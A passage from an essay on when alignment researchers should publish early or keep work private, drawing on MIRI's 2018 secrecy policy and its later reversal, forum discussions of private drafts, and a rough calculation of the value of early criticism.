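Salamon and Rayhawk also suggested leaving "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to take back. This might protect an author's pride, but it makes mistakes harder to find. Turner later regretted presenting shard theory so loosely that critics couldn't easily attack it. An author can leave a better line of retreat by making a definite claim and saying what result would make them withdraw it.

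They also suggested imagining that you have just inherited your life from somebody else, and ignoring "sunk words" as you would try to ignore sunk costs. In Staw's experiment, students who inherited a failing choice put less money into it than those who had made it, although the replications leave that difference in doubt. A researcher could easily try this by asking what they would do with their agenda if a colleague had left it to them, along with all its results so far.

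A commenter on the post proposed "thought quarantine", a period in which readers observe and test a new idea before adopting it. Some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts conveyed so well what it felt like to believe something that the commenter needed a day or two to recover their own judgment. Publishing early can therefore lead readers to settle their views too soon, even if the author remains undecided.

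### MIRI stops publishing by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind much of the early work on alignment, decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), a post that other staff helped write.

One reason was that MIRI expected to reach important insights sooner if its researchers concentrated on new work instead of explaining old work, and if they felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares didn't think outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but couldn't state it mathematically. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the notebooks into a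 few equations.

Soares gave much more space to the fear of speeding up AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do whether or not they are safe. He wrote that MIRI should publish its alignment insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't exceed a known limit. This makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. But the insights might be more like probability theory, which helped people invent systems that classify pictures even though it can't classify any by itself. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one has.

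This fear affected the researchers' thinking as well as their publishing. Soares reported that he and others flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, which he described as "walls within their own heads". They said they could think and brainstorm more freely at retreats and in rooms where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. There they could explore an idea with colleagues first and check whether it was safe to share only before making it public.

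Soares also gave focus as a reason, writing that people don't realise how much of their attention goes to how their work will look until they spend a long time in a closed room. This reason is the closest to the research on commitment, but MIRI didn't consider it a major one by itself, so the policy is a poor example of an organisation hiding its research to keep its beliefs flexible.

Some evidence from the Federal Reserve supports MIRI's premise that people explore more freely in private, since newcomers asked fewer questions, relative to veterans, once they expected publication. But colleagues on a secret project may still feel strong pressure to agree with each other, because they share much more than the students who competed as a team for theatre tickets. People can also commit themselves in private. In Bobocel and Meyer's experiment, private justifications committed people about as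 much as public ones did.

Soares listed the policy's costs openly:

- MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers.
- Outside researchers would not be able to use its insights as they arose.
- Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Secrecy would bring social costs and extra administration.

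He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought research would still go faster overall. The loss of feedback matters most here, because a group that works in private needs some other way to learn that its approach is failing.

### What became of the secret research

Soares's post announcing the secrecy was itself a public commitment. He described the new directions as exciting, invited engineers to join, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Readers could hold MIRI to this optimism without being able to examine the work behind it. Soares did warn that most outsiders would consider the research speculative, and that the evidence for its value was mainly abstract argument.

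A year later, MIRI said it was making steady progress but that the concrete results were disappointing. Then MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had tried to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told a wider audience that the organisation was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

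MIRI reversed itself about two years after a confident public announcement and roughly three years after the work began. Turner took about as long to give up his work on power-seeking, and he published it throughout. The comparison is loose because nobody outside MIRI knows when it got the bad news. Even so, the announcement evidently did not prevent MIRI from changing its mind, though secrecy did not make it do so within months.

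Soares didn't know whether the fault lay with how MIRI had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. Some of his colleagues still had hope in the theory and kept trying to rescue the project. If the work had been public, other researchers might have helped decide between these explanations. Because it was private, an outsider with a similar idea can learn that MIRI tried something like it and failed, but can't learn which mistake to avoid.

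Ambitious research usually fails, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was the cause. Suppose such a project has a 10% chance of success if it is public, and someone thinks secrecy is equally likely to raise that to 20% or make no difference. One failed secret project should only lower their confidence that secrecy helps from 50% to 47%.

During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside. They reported that this led to faster feedback, more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their disagreements, and, as a result, more changes of direction. The largest was the decision to move away from the secret project. Their research was already private before they moved to the countryside, so privacy alone can't explain why they changed course when they did. Working in small groups may have helped, or they may have changed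 course because disappointing results had accumulated.

MIRI didn't obviously lose donations by keeping its work private, which had been one of the predicted costs. Donors gave about $6.4 million in 2020 without seeing most of the work, and MIRI decided it didn't need a winter fundraiser. This support probably made it easier for MIRI to admit failure. But because donors hadn't seen most of the work, they had to rely on MIRI to tell them it had failed, which it did.

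MIRI later reversed its view of outreach too, about five years after publishing a detailed statement of its strategy. In that 2018 statement, it said that it was only trying to make research progress and that persuasion was not where its advantage lay. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he expected policy and communications to take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and wanted to share its thinking with a broad audience. Bourgon's reasons were that alignment research was probably too slow to prevent human extinction and that people had become more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. This reversal tells us less about individual researchers, because an organisation can change its position partly because its staff and leaders change.

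### The case for posting early

The simplest argument for early posting is that a stranger may find in an afternoon a mistake that would otherwise waste years of the author's work. Wei Dai (2017), in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, argued that open forums are good at this because every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in their field, and only one needs to notice that something is promising and tell the others. In ordinary peer review, an editor sends the paper to a few people, and everyone else has to wait.

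Dai added that people comment more carefully when everyone can see what they write. This is plausible, since accountability tends to make people more careful before they have taken a position. But a critic who has called an idea hopeless under their own name has already taken one, and may find it as hard to back down as the author would have, even if the author answers the objection well.

A commenter on Dai's post defended peer review using their own paper as an example. Two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in it that forum readers would probably have ignored. The reviewers found them because the journal required each of them to look for flaws and write several pages. Thousands of people can comment on a forum post, but nobody in particular has to, so the benefit of posting early depends on whether someone competent chooses to read closely.

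The best evidence for posting early would be a researcher who sketched an agenda in public and then dropped or redirected it because of a comment. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of this on the alignment forums. The nearest is Dai's account of how updateless decision theory developed. In this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. When somebody said that Dai had come up with the theory alone, Dai replied that it would probably not exist without the feedback and motivation provided by LessWrong and two earlier mailing lists. So forums seem to have helped a line of research form, which is different from correcting one that was going wrong. Wentworth did reconsider an important goal because of somebody else's argument, but he heard it in person.

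Such cases may still exist, because an author who drops a bad idea a month after posting it has little reason to write a retrospective.

Early posting also lets others build on the work, a benefit MIRI knowingly gave up. Writing for readers can also show authors that they don't understand their own idea. Soares, while arguing for secrecy, wrote that having to write a paper on logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) had left its authors less confused. Expecting publication also seems to have made newcomers at the Federal Reserve prepare more thoroughly. But much of the benefit of writing for readers comes from writing things down, which also works in private. And preparing a case made the debaters overconfident in it.

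Dai admitted that status was a significant motive for contributing, and another commenter found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. This complicates the case for posting, because if people work harder on an idea to win admiration, that motive could also make them reluctant to say the idea was wrong.

### What a caught mistake is worth

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose that a new agenda has a 30% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that a researcher who works alone will discover the flaw after 20 months. Writing an early post takes half a month. If there is a flaw, a reader has a 40% chance of pointing it out at once, and the author then stops. The post saves on average

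0.3 × 0.4 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.9 months

In the other 18% of cases, there is a flaw but no reader notices it. The author still finds it after 20 months, but now has a public argument to defend and may carry on for longer. To cancel the benefit, public commitment would have to delay the author by more than ten months (1.9 / 0.18). None of the experiments suggests a delay that long, although none measured anything like it.

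If readers catch only one fatal flaw in ten, the post saves a tenth of a month on average, and an extra delay of about 11 days is enough to make posting a bad idea. The benefit also shrinks if the author rejects valid criticism. If the author dismisses half of the correct objections, the 40% falls to 20%, and a delay of about three months then cancels the benefit.

A researcher deciding whether to post should first ask how likely readers are to find a real flaw, and then how much harder posting will make it for the researcher to change their mind. The chance of finding a flaw may be high for a proposal that readers can check by reasoning, and is probably low for an agenda whose main claim depends on an experiment nobody has run. These two questions leave out the benefit to other researchers, which favours posting, and the risk of advancing capabilities, which weighs against it.

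### Notes, a few readers, then everyone

Many researchers avoid the choice by showing drafts to a few people first. Wei Dai (2019), in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, noticed that private drafts about AI safety often got ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum. Some of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Dai thought this wasteful, because nobody else would ever see most of the comments, and asked why people preferred to discuss drafts privately.

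One researcher who shared drafts privately gave three reasons. Authors usually know who their best critics are, so a wider audience lowers the average quality of the feedback. Sending someone a draft implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which authors can't offer to every stranger on a forum. Authors can also make embarrassing mistakes in private without leaving a permanent record. A member of the LessWrong team added that a public post feels final, so a second draft seems odd, whereas a shared document can change constantly without anyone noticing.

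One commenter said they could write in a private document that AIs might do some complicated thing without anyone thinking they were sure of it. In public, they felt they had to qualify the remark, and a polished comment took three to five times as long to write. If this is common, public threads contain fewer rough guesses than researchers have, and participants look more settled in their views than they are.

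One participant found private drafts more stressful than public threads because they feared a weak comment would mean no more invitations. They had seen a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident. Another participant had assumed that private discussion felt safer to everybody, and called this a significant update. That participant's change of mind was small, but they made it in public, in reply to a comment, and apparently without difficulty.

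A small group of invited readers meets most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for a useful audience, since they are informed, care about accuracy, and have a good reason to ask questions. But the author also shouldn't know the audience's views, and an author who invites four friends can usually guess what each will say and may shift toward those views before hearing them. The researcher who defended private drafts acknowledged that such a network can become an echo chamber.

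The LessWrong team member suggested showing a plan to one or two people first, and then finding about four with different perspectives. Different perspectives make the group much more likely to catch a fatal flaw. If each of four readers independently has a 15% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. If they all share the same blind spots, the chance could be as low as 15%.

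The first stage, private notes, may also commit people a little, as the experiment with erasable pads suggested. Notes that record reasons for and against an idea, or what the researcher doesn't yet know, are probably safer than notes that argue for it.

Each stage also delays criticism from strangers. By the time the author posts a polished version, they may have defended the agenda to four colleagues and rewritten it three times. Accountability helps most before people settle on a view, so public criticism would arrive when it is least likely to change anything. Researchers outside the author's circle, who have the most to add, see the work last. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* notes that informal networks that pass documents around seem to be the only way to share sensitive alignment work, and that these networks are hard to expand safely.

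Organisations can also take a middle course. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, a year after it had stopped publishing by default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) wrote that MIRI had agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception and that he could keep his research public. He thought the work needed collaboration with other safety researchers and the wider field of machine learning. He would still check each result for possible harm and publish whatever posed no meaningful risk.

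One commenter explained that MIRI's policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide too early whether to publish, not to overrule those who were sure their work should be public. On this view, the default matters most for people who feel uneasy about an idea and can't yet say why, because they can keep thinking about it before deciding whether to publish it.

Hubinger produced a good deal of public work in his first full year at MIRI, including a paper comparing eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI and two new proposals of his own based on debate between AIs. The secret project that failed in the same year is a poor comparison, because it aimed to replace the foundations of machine learning. Hubinger was mostly analysing and extending existing proposals, which is more likely to produce something publishable whatever the rules on secrecy.

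### Questions, conjectures and manifestos

A post that asks a question commits its author to much less than one that announces a research programme, but people who disagree about early posting often treat all posts alike. No experiment has compared the two kinds of post, but Kiesler's account of commitment and the studies of accountability suggest how their risks differ.

| | Question | Conjecture | Manifesto |
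|---|---|---|---|
| What the author stands behind | The problem is worth discussing | One claim is probably true | An entire agenda deserves years of work |
| What critics can easily change | The author's first view | The claim, or how confident the author is | Details of the plan |
| Who may act on it | People who reply | People who test the claim | Students, employees and donors |
| Main risk | Drifting toward the popular answer | Defending the claim because it is one's own | Feeling responsible for everyone who followed |

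Posting a question brings criticism at the stage when it can do the most good. Dai's post about private documents asked a question, and it drew out reasons on both sides because readers had no thesis to attack. But an author without a position is the easiest to sway, as Tetlock's participants were. An author can reduce this risk by privately writing down a probability before reading the replies, though they will become a little attached to it.

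Authors should attach a probability to a conjecture, as Turner did in giving shard theory a 5% chance of being a fairly direct path to a solution. An author who publishes a low probability has less to defend later, because it isn't embarrassing when a long shot fails. Other researchers can also use the probability to decide how much of their own time to risk on the idea. Including a way to test the conjecture is even better.

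Someone who publishes a manifesto is asking other people to act, and the consequences are hard to undo. MIRI's 2018 post was partly an appeal for engineers to join its new research. When that research failed, some of the staff working on it left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Scher and Cooper found in experiments that people who feel responsible for unwanted consequences tend to defend what they argued for. MIRI changed course anyway, but an author who has persuaded friends to move cities for an agenda has a strong reason to hope it works.

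Manifestos also tend to come late in an author's thinking, because people usually develop an idea for some time before calling for years of work on it. This makes a manifesto a bad place to seek basic criticism, even though it is especially likely to need it. An author could post the main assumptions as separate questions or conjectures several months earlier, when any of them would still be easy to drop.

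A researcher who has to keep their research secret can still say publicly what would count as failure. In 2018, MIRI could have kept its methods private and still named the problems it expected to solve by the end of 2020. Readers would have known in December 2020 how far short it had fallen, and its staff would have had a set date to consider whether to continue.
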